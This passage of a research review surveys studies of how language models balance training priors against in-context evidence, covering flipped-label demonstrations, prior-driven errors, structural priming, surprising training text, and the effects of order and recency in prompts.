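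Gao and Gao also removed attention heads one at a time. Removing some heads increased the influence of word meaning, so those heads normally suppress it. Their combined effect was 1.7 units of log odds in the smallest model and 4.0 in the largest. Models with stronger suppression also tended to follow flipped labels more, but four models from one family are too few to show that the suppression is the cause.

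Post-training did not shift the balance much in Qwen3-4B. It multiplied both pulls by roughly 2.5, to 7.30 for the demonstrations and 6.75 for meaning, which leaves log odds of 0.55 for the flipped label. But in Flan-PaLM, instruction tuning had shifted the balance towards meaning, so its effect on flipped labels seems to depend on the model or the training data.

### Stated redefinitions in newer models

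No published study appears to have run the flipped-label test on the frontier or reasoning models of 2026. The nearest results come from prompts that state a new meaning instead of demonstrating it. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) used 1,244 such questions. GPT-6-astra followed the stated meaning in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models used the ordinary meaning about 98% of the time, so a single statement was enough to reverse a strong default. A model has less to work out from an explicit definition than from examples, so these models might do worse with flipped demonstrations.

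In a smaller model, a single sentence could override a redefinition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse", and then to complete sentences such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 word pairs, the redefinition raised the probability of the substitute word from about zero to 59% and lowered that of the usual word from 18% to 2%. But when a sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way came between the redefinition and the sentence to be completed, "mouse" became the more likely completion again. The same added sentence had almost no effect when the prompt contained no redefinition. It always came after the redefinition, so its recency may have contributed to the reversal.

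### When the demonstrations fit two rules

With flipped labels, the evidence in the prompt contradicts the model's default. Ambiguous demonstrations support two rules equally well, so the model's choice between them depends on its default. In the log-odds form of Bayes' rule, the evidence term is then zero and only the prior log odds remain.

In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) tested two versions of GPT-3 with prompts whose labels fit two rules. One prompt labelled positive film reviews "1" and negative restaurant reviews "0", so the labels could stand for either the sentiment or the subject of the review. To find out which rule each model had used, they tested it on reviews where the two rules disagree, such as positive restaurant reviews.

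Both models strongly preferred sentiment to alternatives such as the review's subject, length and final punctuation mark. In tasks with pairs of sentences, the base model, davinci, tended to use superficial features such as shared words. The post-trained text-davinci-002 relied more on whether one sentence followed logically from the other, or on the answer to the question. For toxic comments, neither model had a clear preference. Si and colleagues did not trace these preferences to the training data, so it is unclear how much they reflect training frequency.

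The researchers then tried to make the models use the alternative feature. The table shows how often the answers agreed with that feature, averaged over all tasks. A score of 50% means no preference.

| Change to the prompt | davinci | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 30.5% |
| An instruction to use the feature | 44.5% | 54.7% |
| Label words that name the feature | 62.5% | 54.9% |
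| An explanation after each demonstration | 61.2% | 64.3% |
| Half the demonstrations fit only that feature | 65.5% | 51.6% |

Instructions did not help the base model. In the post-trained model, they raised average agreement by 24 points, but only to a little over half. The effect also varied widely between features. An instruction to use a text's genre (government document or fiction) raised agreement in text-davinci-002 from 28.7% to 70.7%, whereas an instruction to use shared words lowered it from 39.2% to 35.4%.

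In the last row, eight of the sixteen demonstrations contradicted the model's preferred rule. A single contradiction would have been enough for a learner that looked for a rule consistent with every example. Yet text-davinci-002 was almost evenly split, which suggests that the contradictions counted as only weak evidence against a strong default. Both models date from before 2023, and newer ones may respond to instructions much better.

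### Correct answers that are unlikely strings

Even when a task has a fixed rule and one correct answer, a model's default can interfere if that answer is rare in text. Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, gave the post-trained version of Llama 3 8B three such tasks: counting a row of identical letters, forming an acronym from the first letters of several words, and decoding words in which every letter had been moved along the alphabet.

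The model counted letters well when the answer was a multiple of ten, but scored 0% for most other numbers. It never answered with most of the numbers between 1 and 100, although the correct answers were spread evenly over that range. In the other two tasks, it did better when the answer was a common word.

One decoding error shows how a common answer can displace the right one. Moving each letter of "jogjefm" back one place in the alphabet gives "infidel". The model wrote out all seven letters correctly but then answered "infield". The correct word begins with the token "inf", but the model produced the more common token "in" and completed it with "field".

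Suppose, using invented numbers, that the decoded letters make "inf" ten times as likely as "in", but the model's default makes "in" forty times as likely as "inf". The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of "in", the wrong token, even though the model has decoded the word. If something reduced the default advantage from forty to five, the odds would become 2 to 1 in favour of "inf", without the model needing any new information about the cipher.

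Zhang and colleagues tried to weaken the default by adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" to the prompt. They also fine-tuned a single layer of the network on examples of each task.

| Version | Counting | Decoding | Acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 11.5% | 31.9% | 12.8% |
| With the added instruction | 49.2% | 34.5% | 46.3% |
| One layer fine-tuned | 72.3% | 99.4% | 99.9% |

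The instruction roughly quadrupled accuracy on counting and acronyms. Since it explains nothing about either task, the model must already have been able to solve many of the problems it had been getting wrong. The instruction might also have made the model work more carefully, which would be a separate reason for the improvement. The gain in decoding could be due to chance, even though the "infidel" example is the most direct evidence that the model had worked out the answer before giving a different one.

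The fine-tuning results are further evidence that the model already computed what it needed. None of the test answers had appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model could not have memorised them. A model that correctly counts 43 letters without having seen 43 as an answer must represent that length in some way. Fine-tuning also helped less with multiplication and with writing out a given number of letters, where the correct answers are all rare and the default behaviour does not obviously favour any one answer. But the fine-tuning used 2,000 to 8,000 examples, which may have taught the model part of the procedure.

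Zhang and colleagues tried to read the answers directly from the network using probes, small classifiers that predict an answer from the network's activations. The probes' accuracy fell to zero on answers absent from the training data, so the evidence that the model had already computed the right answer is mostly indirect.

### Frequent shortcuts

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose a general account of such errors, in which the model picks out a feature of the prompt, called a key, and retrieves a task associated with it. In their example, a person wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The person should drive, because the car has to get there too. Hu and colleagues suggest that many models answer "walk" because text links short distances with walking more often than it links car washes with bringing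 a car.

Their theorem gives an approximate lower limit for the odds of the shortcut answer against the correct one:

P(shortcut) / P(correct) ≳ [f(shortcut) / f(correct)] × [c(shortcut) / c(correct)]

Here f is how often the feature and its associated task occur together in training, and c is the probability of each answer once the model has selected that feature and task. If the shortcut is twenty times as frequent and the values of c are equal, the model favours the shortcut by at least about 20 to 1.

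The derivation assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two features. This effectively removes the evidence term from Bayes' rule, so frequency unsurprisingly decides the outcome. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger evidence in the prompt can prevent the error, but the theorem does not quantify how much is needed.

Their first experiment used 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that broadly fitted both people, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. The researchers also asked about these facts separately, to check whether the model had learned them. The next table shows the results at two levels of reasoning effort.

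| Model | Errors, less reasoning | Errors, more reasoning | Share of errors with both facts known, less reasoning | Share of errors with both facts known, more reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

Gemini helped to write the questions, which may have affected its scores. When the prompt included profiles of both scientists, the models made no errors in six of the eight conditions and had error rates of at most 3.4% in the other two. The models could therefore compare the candidates when given the facts, but had difficulty retrieving the decisive fact and using it during the comparison.

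It is less clear that frequency caused the errors. Hu and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they measured fame by the length, page views and links of each scientist's Wikipedia page. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models simply preferred the more frequent name. GPT-5.2 with more reasoning was wrong in 8.2% of these cases and 13.5% of the rest. The researchers suggest that the shortcuts come from specific associations, such as a person's link to an award or institution, but nobody has counted those in the training data.

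The second experiment used 500 everyday choices like the car-wash example. In one, a tester is waiting to check the brakes on a trailer, and the model has to choose between towing the trailer there and walking over without it. Claude chose wrongly in 16.2% of questions, GPT in 8.8%, Gemini in 3.6% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. Here the prompt itself contained the deciding condition, although a model could still fail to infer what it implied in practice.

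### Not knowing a rule and not expressing it

A model may answer wrongly because it has not learned the rule, or because something else determines its output even though it has. Accuracy on the original task cannot distinguish these cases. Researchers need a second test that keeps the rule but removes the competing default. Using "foo" and "bar" as labels does this for the flipped-label task, and the separate factual questions do it for the scientists.

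Another approach is to look inside the network, but the results can be hard to interpret. Liu converted the activations at each layer of Llama-3.2-1B into provisional predictions. In the prompts where every label was "cat", the middle layers favoured "dog" for almost every description of a dog, and the later layers reversed this. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and then overrides it. But Liu measured accuracy only on descriptions of dogs, so middle layers that favoured "dog" for any description would have scored just as well. Even with balanced labels, accuracy fell from about 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end.

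Demonstrations can also reveal an ability that a default normally hides. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models that answer questions about images. These models often answer that a peacock pictured with three legs has two. A few examples with other animals may be enough to correct the answer if the model can count legs in pictures but defaults to the usual number for birds, whereas they should not help much if it cannot count them.

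The researchers used ordinary and altered images for five tasks, including counting legs and naming the shapes of road signs. With 16 demonstrations, Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on altered images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. If the demonstrations had only taught the model how to format its answers, accuracy should have risen about equally on both. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions gained less, and their gains were less concentrated on the altered images. In the leg-counting task, the largest model gained 29.4 points on altered animals but lost 6.3 on ordinary ones. Some of its gain on altered animals may therefore come from a general shift away from the typical number of legs, rather than from counting the legs in the picture.

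## Priming by rare and surprising text

A prompt can change a model's behaviour through priming, even if the prompt states no fact, gives no instruction and demonstrates no task. In priming, earlier text makes a related word or form more likely later. Structural priming is when the form of a sentence carries over. For example, English speakers can describe a transfer with the double-object form ("The guest threw the lady the pot") or the prepositional form ("The guest threw the pot to the lady"). People who have just read or heard one form are more likely to use it in their next sentence, even if that sentence is about something else.

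Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured this effect by comparing the log probability of one target sentence after two primes with the same content but different forms:

priming effect = log P(target | matching prime) − log P(target | non-matching prime)

For the double-object target above, the matching prime might be "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken" and the non-matching prime "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker". Whole sentences in this data have an average probability of around 10⁻¹⁸. If the target has a probability of 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the matching prime and 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ after the non-matching one, the priming effect is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At such low probabilities, this is almost equal to the change in log odds. The target is the same both times, so its frequency largely cancels out.

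Sinclair and colleagues found that GPT2-large gave double-object targets a higher probability after a matching prime in 72% of cases, and prepositional targets in 65%, although prime and target shared no words. The figures were 81% for passive sentences and 61% for active ones, which are much more common in English. But only two of the eleven models showed positive effects for all four structures. Adding primes of the same form increased the effect, much as extra demonstrations do. However, they compared several matching primes with a single non-matching one, so the prompts also differed in length.

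### Rarer structures prime more strongly

Less expected sentence structures tend to prime people more strongly, a pattern known as the inverse frequency effect. For example, "give" occurs more often in the double-object form ("give her the book") than in the prepositional form ("give the book to her"). A prepositional sentence with "give" is therefore more surprising, and it increases later use of the prepositional form more than a double-object sentence increases later use of the double-object form. Rarity here means how seldom the form occurs with that verb.

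Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, found the same pattern in models that mostly had about 7 billion parameters. Primes had a larger effect when their surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned them, was higher. Double-object priming was also stronger with verbs for which the model assigned a higher probability to the prepositional form, and vice versa.

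These models gave the prepositional form a higher probability for most verbs, and double-object sentences had the stronger priming effect. In people, the prepositional form usually has the stronger effect. The inverse frequency effect can explain both results if it depends on how likely each structure is for the particular model or person. Words shared between prime and target influenced priming more than surprise did. These included small words such as "the" and "to", which have little effect on structural priming in people. All the predictors together explained only about a quarter of the variance.

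Whether a rare form primes more strongly can also depend on how researchers measure the increase. Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had seven base models complete sentences that began with words such as "The student sent the". Double-object completions increased more relative to their baseline, but prepositional completions, which were already more common, increased more in absolute terms. In an invented example, a rise from 2% to 6% is smaller in percentage points than a rise from 10% to 20%, but larger in log odds (1.1 against 0.8). The experiment's counts are approximate because the program that classified the completions missed 35% to 42% of the double-object sentences in hand-labelled samples.

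### Model replies in human conversations

Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, looked for priming across many structures at once in 707 written English dialogues. Eight Llama and Gemma base models and their eight instruction-tuned versions replaced one speaker's turns, replying at the same 1,901 points as the original human speakers.

A parser identified the grammar rules in each turn, such as the rule that a noun phrase can consist of a determiner and a noun. For every rule in the preceding human turn, Eberstadt recorded whether the reply used it too. Some overlap would occur by chance, so Eberstadt also compared each reply with a human turn from an unrelated conversation.

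In all sixteen models, the true preceding turn increased the odds of reuse by a factor of 2.0 to 4.3 for a rule of average frequency. The increase was larger for rarer rules in every model. For a rule one-tenth as common, the log odds rose by a further 0.5 to 1.2.

Instruction tuning weakened this bias towards rare rules. The tuned models' replies shared more rules with the preceding turn than the base models' replies did, and the difference was larger for common rules. But the tuned models' replies also shared more rules with unrelated turns, because they contained more grammatical structure. Among replies with equal amounts of structure, the tuned models' odds of reusing a rule were about 40% lower than the base models'. A simple count of shared rules would therefore wrongly suggest that instruction tuning makes models more sensitive to the preceding turn.

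In seven of eight cases, the base models' reuse leaned more towards rare rules than the original human replies did. The tuned models had no consistent pattern. Four leaned more towards common rules than people did, one leaned more towards rare rules, and three did not clearly differ.

The tilt towards rare rules may come partly from shared topics, as Eberstadt acknowledges. Consecutive turns usually share a topic, and unusual constructions are often tied to particular topics or words, so a reply might contain the same rare rule without any structural priming. The comparison with unrelated turns covered only the models' replies, so we cannot use it to determine whether human replies in these dialogues have the same tilt.

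### Surprise as error or as evidence

One explanation for the inverse frequency effect in people is error-driven learning. A listener predicts which structure will come next and adjusts in proportion to the error, so a rare structure causes a larger adjustment. Language models learn this way in training. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) tested whether something similar happens when a model reads a prompt.

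The study measured each model's preference for the double-object or prepositional form with 22 verbs. After fine-tuning on a single prime sentence, the smallest GPT-2 model showed the inverse frequency effect, as expected. When the prime was in the prompt instead, none of the three GPT-2 models showed the effect. The three Llama 2 models showed it consistently only after double-object primes, and only when the recipient was a pronoun ("gave her a book"). With pronouns, GPT-3 showed it after both kinds of prime.

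The effect was smaller than ordinary structural priming, even in GPT-3. Changing the prime from the double-object to the prepositional form raised the prepositional form's share of the probability by about 18 percentage points. The fitted line implies a difference of about 8 points between a verb that always takes one form and a verb that always takes the other.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is error-driven, at least in this case. But Bayes' rule can produce the same pattern without an error signal. As an invented example, suppose a writer either uses the prepositional form at each verb's normal rate or habitually uses it 90% of the time. One prepositional sentence triples the odds that the writer has the habit if the verb's normal rate is 30%, but raises them by only an eighth if the normal rate is 80%. The rarer combination is stronger evidence of the habit because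 a writer without the habit is less likely to produce it.

This reading may also explain why some surprising text primes weakly. When Sinclair and colleagues used nonsensical primes, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the priming effect shrank for double-object and passive targets and turned negative for prepositional-object and active ones. Nonsense is unlikely whichever form the writer prefers, so its oddness is little help in predicting the form of the next sentence.

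Zhou, McCoy and Frank later built steering vectors from Llama-2-13B's activations after prime sentences and added them to its activations on sentences without a prime (*Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, 2026). From layer 15 of 40 onwards, the vectors reproduced ordinary priming but not the inverse frequency effect. Vectors from verbs that prefer the prepositional form pushed the model further towards that form, but under the inverse frequency effect, they should have pushed it less. The vectors did contain information about the mismatch between the verb's preference and the prime. Editing that information shifted the model's choices by graded amounts, but simply adding the vectors did not make the model use it.

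The belief-dynamics formula treats steering as a fixed offset, which would behave like this because it shifts a preference regardless of how surprising the prime was. However, the researchers took their vectors only from the verb's position, and the relevant signal may appear later in the sentence.

### Surprising text in training

A surprising text can also affect a model that has trained on it, even when the text is not in the prompt. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, created 1,320 texts by placing each of twelve keywords, such as "vermilion", "Guatemala" and "electrician", in 110 contexts. These ranged from true statements to scrambled words. One text falsely stated that people most often associate joy with the colour vermilion.

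The researchers trained a model on one text at a time by inserting it into 20 to 40 consecutive batches of other training data. They then tested the keyword on unrelated prompts with the same theme, such as the beginning of a sentence about the colour of sand. After learning the text about joy, a model wrote that polluted water could be vermilion. The priming score is the average, over the test prompts, of

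P(keyword after training) / P(keyword before training)

If the keyword's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 on one prompt and from 0.0002 to 0.002 on another, the ratios are 100 and 10, and the score is 55.

The best predictor of this score, among eight measurements made before training, was the probability that the model gave the keyword in its original text. Keywords with a probability below about 1 in 1,000 tended to intrude on the other prompts, while more predictable ones rarely did. The pattern also held among the 110 texts that shared a keyword, so it cannot be explained by rare words having more room to rise in probability. It appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2, three presentations of a text were enough to produce it, even when they were 20 batches apart.

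When Sun and colleagues put the texts in the prompt instead of training the model on them, the relation between a word's surprise and its influence was much weaker, though still visible for some keywords.

The researchers say that the mechanism behind this priming remains unknown. One possible explanation is that learning a surprising text requires larger changes to the weights, which then affect other prompts. In PaLM 2, memorisation of the text and its intrusion on other prompts rose together during the first few training steps, but they did not in Gemma or Llama.

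Two methods reduced the intrusion while still letting the model learn the text. The first, called "stepping stones", rewrites the text so that intermediate ideas lead up to the surprising word and make it more predictable. On 48 of the texts that caused the most priming, this lowered the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in Gemma and Llama. Rewriting also changes a text in other ways, but ordinary paraphrases and added logical consequences reduced priming less, which supports the idea that the keyword's low probability partly caused it. The second method discards the largest 8% of the changes to the weights. It lowered the score by a median of 96% in PaLM 2 without harming the model's predictions on Wikipedia text.

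### One bad passage among twenty

Information can also be rare within a prompt, whatever its frequency in training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering for Trustworthiness*, studied prompts that mix reliable and unreliable passages, using a rule from research on animal learning. The Rescorla–Wagner rule describes how an animal's association with a stimulus, such as a sound, changes with each new experience of it:

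ΔV_i = α_i β (λ − V_i − γ × the sum of the other associations)

V_i is the current strength of the association, α_i is how noticeable the stimulus is, β is the animal's learning rate, and λ is the maximum total strength. γ, normally 1, sets how much the other associations count.

For a language model, Wang and colleagues let V_i stand for the probability that the answer draws on one type of information in the prompt. These probabilities add up to 1, and λ is also 1, so the rule becomes

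ΔV_i = α_i β (1 − γ)(1 − V_i)

If α_i β (1 − γ) is 0.2, another passage of a given type raises that type's share by 19 percentage points when the share is 5%, but by only 4 when it is 80%. (The paper divides by 1 − γ, but substituting the values gives a product.)

This advantage for the less prominent type depends on changing γ. When γ has its normal value of 1, the bracket in the original rule is the same for every stimulus, and the adapted rule predicts no change. The animal research therefore gives the adapted rule little support, so evidence for it has to come from tests on language models.

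In the main test, each prompt contained twenty passages, and the researchers varied how many were inappropriate, such as fake news or hate speech. They rotated the passages' positions so that order would not affect the average. GPT-4o scored each answer for agreement with a reference answer and for the absence of inappropriate material. The table gives Qwen2's combined scores before and after the researchers fine-tuned it to judge each passage before answering.

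| Inappropriate passages out of 20 | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.1 | 77.6 |
| 1 | 61.9 | 76.4 |
| 2 | 59.2 | 75.1 |
| 5 | 59.3 | 75.8 |
| 10 | 55.2 | 75.5 |
| 19 | 47.8 | 76.2 |

The first bad passage lowered the original model's score by 12 points, and the next eighteen together lowered it by only 14 more. One fake news item among twenty accurate passages lowered the quality of GPT-4o's answers by 23%.

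The adapted rule predicts this shape, but so would any account in which repeated evidence has diminishing returns. The scoring may also contribute, because an answer loses much of its cleanliness score after mentioning one piece of fake news. Even if each rare passage gets extra weight, the model may still favour the majority view. In Schuster's experiments with conflicting sources, repeating a statement could make models prefer it. The fine-tuned model's nearly flat scores suggest that training can largely remove this sensitivity.

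### How rarity can work in both directions

In the belief-dynamics formula, b is the prior log odds and γN^(1−α) is the evidence from the prompt. The inverse frequency effect suggests that training frequency can affect γ, although the formula appears to tie it only to b. A behaviour that was rare in training has low prior odds, but an example of it in the prompt may shift the odds more than an example of a common behaviour would, because the model gave it a low probability.

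The two effects can cancel out. In the earlier worked example, the crossover came at 16 demonstrations for b = −4 and at 36 for b = −6, with γ = 1 in both cases. But if the second behaviour were rarer, and its rarity made each demonstration count 1.5 times as much, γ would be 1.5 and the crossover would be (6/1.5)² = 16. An experimenter who compared only the crossover points would conclude that frequency had no effect, when it had changed both b and γ.

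A prompt's salience can therefore change with training frequency even when its wording stays the same. This might partly explain why models accept rare false capitals more readily than common ones. Experimenters can still measure surprise before a test, as Sun and colleagues did, so it meets the requirement that salience be settled in advance. Unlike position or the number of copies, however, surprise has to be measured separately for each model, because the same sentence may be more surprising to one model than to another.

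Researchers could separate the two effects by training small models on controlled text, varying how common a structure is, and fitting b and γ at each frequency. Priming also affects what people write, so a model trained on human text could reproduce the inverse frequency effect by imitating that writing, without itself giving surprising text extra weight. Jumelet and colleagues recommend controlling the training data for this reason.

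## Order and recency, in the prompt and in training

The belief-dynamics formula predicts that shuffling the demonstrations in a prompt leaves the answer unchanged, but early tests contradicted this. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 four labelled film reviews and tried every order. Changing the order could raise its accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. In one case with two reviews, accuracy was 88.5% with the negative review first and 51.3% with it last.

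"Calibrate Before Use" traced the instability to three biases. The model favoured the label that occurred most often in the prompt, the label that came last, and label words that were common in pretraining text. In this report's terms, these are effects of repetition, recency and training frequency.

Recency could have a very strong effect. After two positive reviews followed by two negative ones, the model mostly answered "Negative". After three positive reviews and then one negative, it still answered "Negative" almost 90% of the time. If each step back in the prompt multiplies a demonstration's weight by d, the single negative review can outweigh the three positive ones only if d + d² + d³ is less than 1, which requires d to be below about 0.54. The total weight of all demonstrations could then never exceed about 2.2 times the weight of the last one, which is hard to reconcile with models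 that keep responding to dozens of demonstrations. An extra boost for the last demonstration, or a default preference for the word "Negative", could also explain the result. The effect was weaker when the task was recalling facts. The model overused the answers from the four demonstrations, from first to last, by 8.5, 8.3, 14.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

Training frequency also affected the model's answers when it had to name topics without demonstrations. It answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although all 14 topics were equally common in the task. How often it chose a topic had a correlation of 0.67 with how often the topic's name appeared on the web.

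### Calibration

To correct these biases, Zhao and colleagues replaced the review to be labelled with a string with no content, such as "N/A". After one pair of demonstrations, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being Positive. The string supports neither label, so the excess over 50% measures the combined bias. Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability for a real review by its probability for "N/A" and picks the label with the larger result.

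Suppose a new review gets 58% for Positive and 42% for Negative. Calibration divides these by 0.618 and 0.382, giving 0.94 and 1.10, so the calibrated answer is Negative. In log odds of Positive, the method subtracts log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48 from every prediction made with that prompt, which moves this review from 0.32 to −0.16.

With four demonstrations, calibration raised the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on film reviews from 59.1% to 79.9%. The 175-billion-parameter model improved only from 93.6% to 94.3%, since it had little bias to correct on this task. The smaller model's accuracy still varied considerably across sets of demonstrations after calibration, with the standard deviation falling from 10.2 points to 7.8. Calibration also removes the three biases together, so it cannot separate the effect of recency from that of repetition.

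### Equal counts in different orders

An experimenter can separate the effect of order from that of label frequency by keeping the number of demonstrations per label equal and changing only their order. With three positive (P) and three negative (N) reviews, comparing PPPNNN with NNNPPP would not isolate recency, because the label that comes last in one order comes first in the other. A preference for the last demonstration could therefore cancel a preference for the first. Each order also ends in a run of three identical labels, which the model might continue.

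It is better to use all 20 possible orders and group them by their first and last labels. The reviews should also rotate through the positions, so that an unusually clear one is not always last. The log odds in this table are invented.

| First label | Last label | Example | Number of orders | Average log odds of "Positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | PNPNNP | 4 | 1.5 |
| Positive | Negative | PNPPNN | 6 | −0.1 |
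| Negative | Positive | NPNNPP | 6 | 1.1 |
| Negative | Negative | NPPNPN | 4 | −0.5 |

If each position adds a fixed weight for its label, the last position counts 0.6 more than the first (half the difference between the two middle rows), and the two end positions together count 1.0 more than two average middle ones (half the difference between the top and bottom rows). The last position therefore counts 0.8 more than an average middle one, and the first counts 0.2 more. The model's default preference for "Positive" is 0.5, the average of the four rows.

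Comparing these orders cannot show how much a demonstration counts in total, because adding the same amount to all six weights changes nothing. To measure that, the experimenter has to change the number of positive and negative reviews. Suppose four positive and two negative reviews, averaged over every order, give log odds of 1.5, which is 1.0 above the default. The two surplus positive reviews account for that difference, so each positive review adds an average of 0.5. A positive review then adds 0.33 in a middle position and 1.13 in the last, or 3.4 times as much. This calculation assumes that the weights add up, without the diminishing returns found in the persona experiments.

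### Reordering instructions

Order also affects instructions that are compatible with one another. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave models tasks with seven constraints, such as a required language, a word limit or a ban on commas. They ranked the constraints by how often models failed them and described each order with an index:

index = (pairs with the harder constraint first − pairs with the easier one first) / all pairs

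The index is 1 when the seven constraints run from hardest to easiest and −1 when they run from easiest to hardest. Putting the hardest constraints first instead of last raised the share of constraints that Llama-3-8B satisfied from 53.3% to 61.0%. When the user added the constraints over successive turns, the same change raised the share from 44.5% to 70.7%.

The same order may have helped for different reasons. Within one message, the hard requirement to answer in a given language benefited from moving to the front, as compliance rose from 28% to 67%. The easy content constraints, such as adding a postscript, lost 7 points by moving to the end. Over several turns, the content constraints did far better at the end, rising from 17% to 87%, while length constraints did worse at the beginning. This looks like an advantage for early constraints within a message and for late ones across turns,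 although some types do not fit. (The next section covers how instructions lose force as turns accumulate.)

The effect does not always appear within a single message. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent relationship between an instruction's place in a list and how often models followed it.

### Later in the prompt and said to be newer

The last document in a prompt may not be the newest. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) varied both order and date. Seven open models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, received a list of risk readings and a written summary that supported opposite predictions for the next minute. In one experiment, timestamps showed that one source was newer. In another, both sources covered the same period, but one was marked as unreliable, either by deleting half the readings or by adding a note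 that the summary came from partly corrupted data. The newer or more reliable source was always right, and it came first in half of the comparison and last in the other half.

Accuracy was generally higher when the correct source came last. The models also followed timestamps more consistently than signs of reliability, and Gemma-2-9B did so in either order. However, a list with half its readings missing still clearly supports one answer, whereas an old reading is much less useful for predicting the next minute, so the two cues weren't equally good reasons to switch. The result therefore doesn't show that models generally favour newer information over more reliable information.

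Position mattered most when the observations were paired with a forecast from an external tool, which was always wrong. The Qwen3 and Gemma models were often close to zero accuracy when the observations came first and the forecast last. Reversing the order improved accuracy substantially.

Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, found the opposite effect of position in Gemma 4-e4b, a small Google model. Two short documents recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", as the answer to a question. Fitch framed one as an official guideline and the other as a newer team update, used four versions of each prompt, and measured e, the log odds of "Waterfall" against "Agile". The last column gives the values implied by the reported averages over 13 word pairs.

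| Version | First document | Second document | e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall | 0.79 |
| 2 | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile | 1.32 |
| 3 | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile | −0.79 |
| 4 | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall | −1.32 |

effect of framing = (e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)/4 = 1.05

effect of coming last = (e₁ − e₂ − e₃ + e₄)/4 = −0.27

A bias toward the word "Waterfall" would raise all four values equally and cancel out of both formulas. The update's word had a probability of about 79% when the update came first and 69% when it came last. Framing therefore had about four times the effect of position, but "newer" was always paired with "team" and "older" with "official", so the effect of newness alone is unknown. The model favoured the first document in all ten wordings that Fitch tested, by between 0.17 and 0.88, so a position effect measured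 with one wording may be several times too large or too small for another.

In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of stated dates by adding them to two equally relevant passages without changing the passages' order. They gave the passage the model had preferred a date of 1980 and the other a date of 2025, which reversed up to 25% of preferences on average. They also dated 100 ranked passages, giving the top one the oldest date and each lower one a date one year later, and asked models to rerank them. The top ten became up to 4.8 years newer on average, compared with 90 years if the models had sorted purely by date. Even these modest figures may be too high, because the preferred passages always received the older dates, so any disruption from the added text would also have looked like a preference for newer passages.

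An earlier statement still influences a model after later text explicitly corrects it. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gave models a day for a meeting and then a correction with a different day. The control prompt gave the first day for a dinner instead, so both prompts mentioned the same two days. In eight of nine models, the original statement about the meeting multiplied the odds of the outdated day by 1.8 to 10 relative to the control (an increase of 0.6 to 2.3 in log odds).

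### What decides the direction

Preferences for the first item also appear in larger tasks. In *Lost at the End* (2026), models answered questions about images using retrieved passages. In all six combinations of model and test, accuracy was 16 to 26 points higher when the correct passage came first than when it came last. The correct passage helped about as little in the middle as at the end.

The order of sources can affect models differently even when the prompts are the same. *The SMeL Test* (2025) tested models on questions where a reliable and an unreliable source disagreed. When the sources were Encyclopaedia Britannica and Reddit, Llama 3.3 70B was 9 to 24 points more accurate with the reliable source first. GPT-4o was 7 to 22 points more accurate with the reliable source second, and o3-mini, a reasoning model, showed no clear difference.

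A model that favours the first of two conflicting instructions when they share a message may favour the later one when they are in separate messages. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models pairs of instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two ways of capitalising a name in code. They tested each pair in both orders without changing the wording, and ran some models both with and without reasoning, for 26 configurations in total. When both instructions were in one message, models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either. When each instruction had its own message, that range fell to 23% to 63%, and 16 configurations followed the later instruction more often. Results with both instructions in one message therefore do not predict which instruction a model will follow in a conversation.

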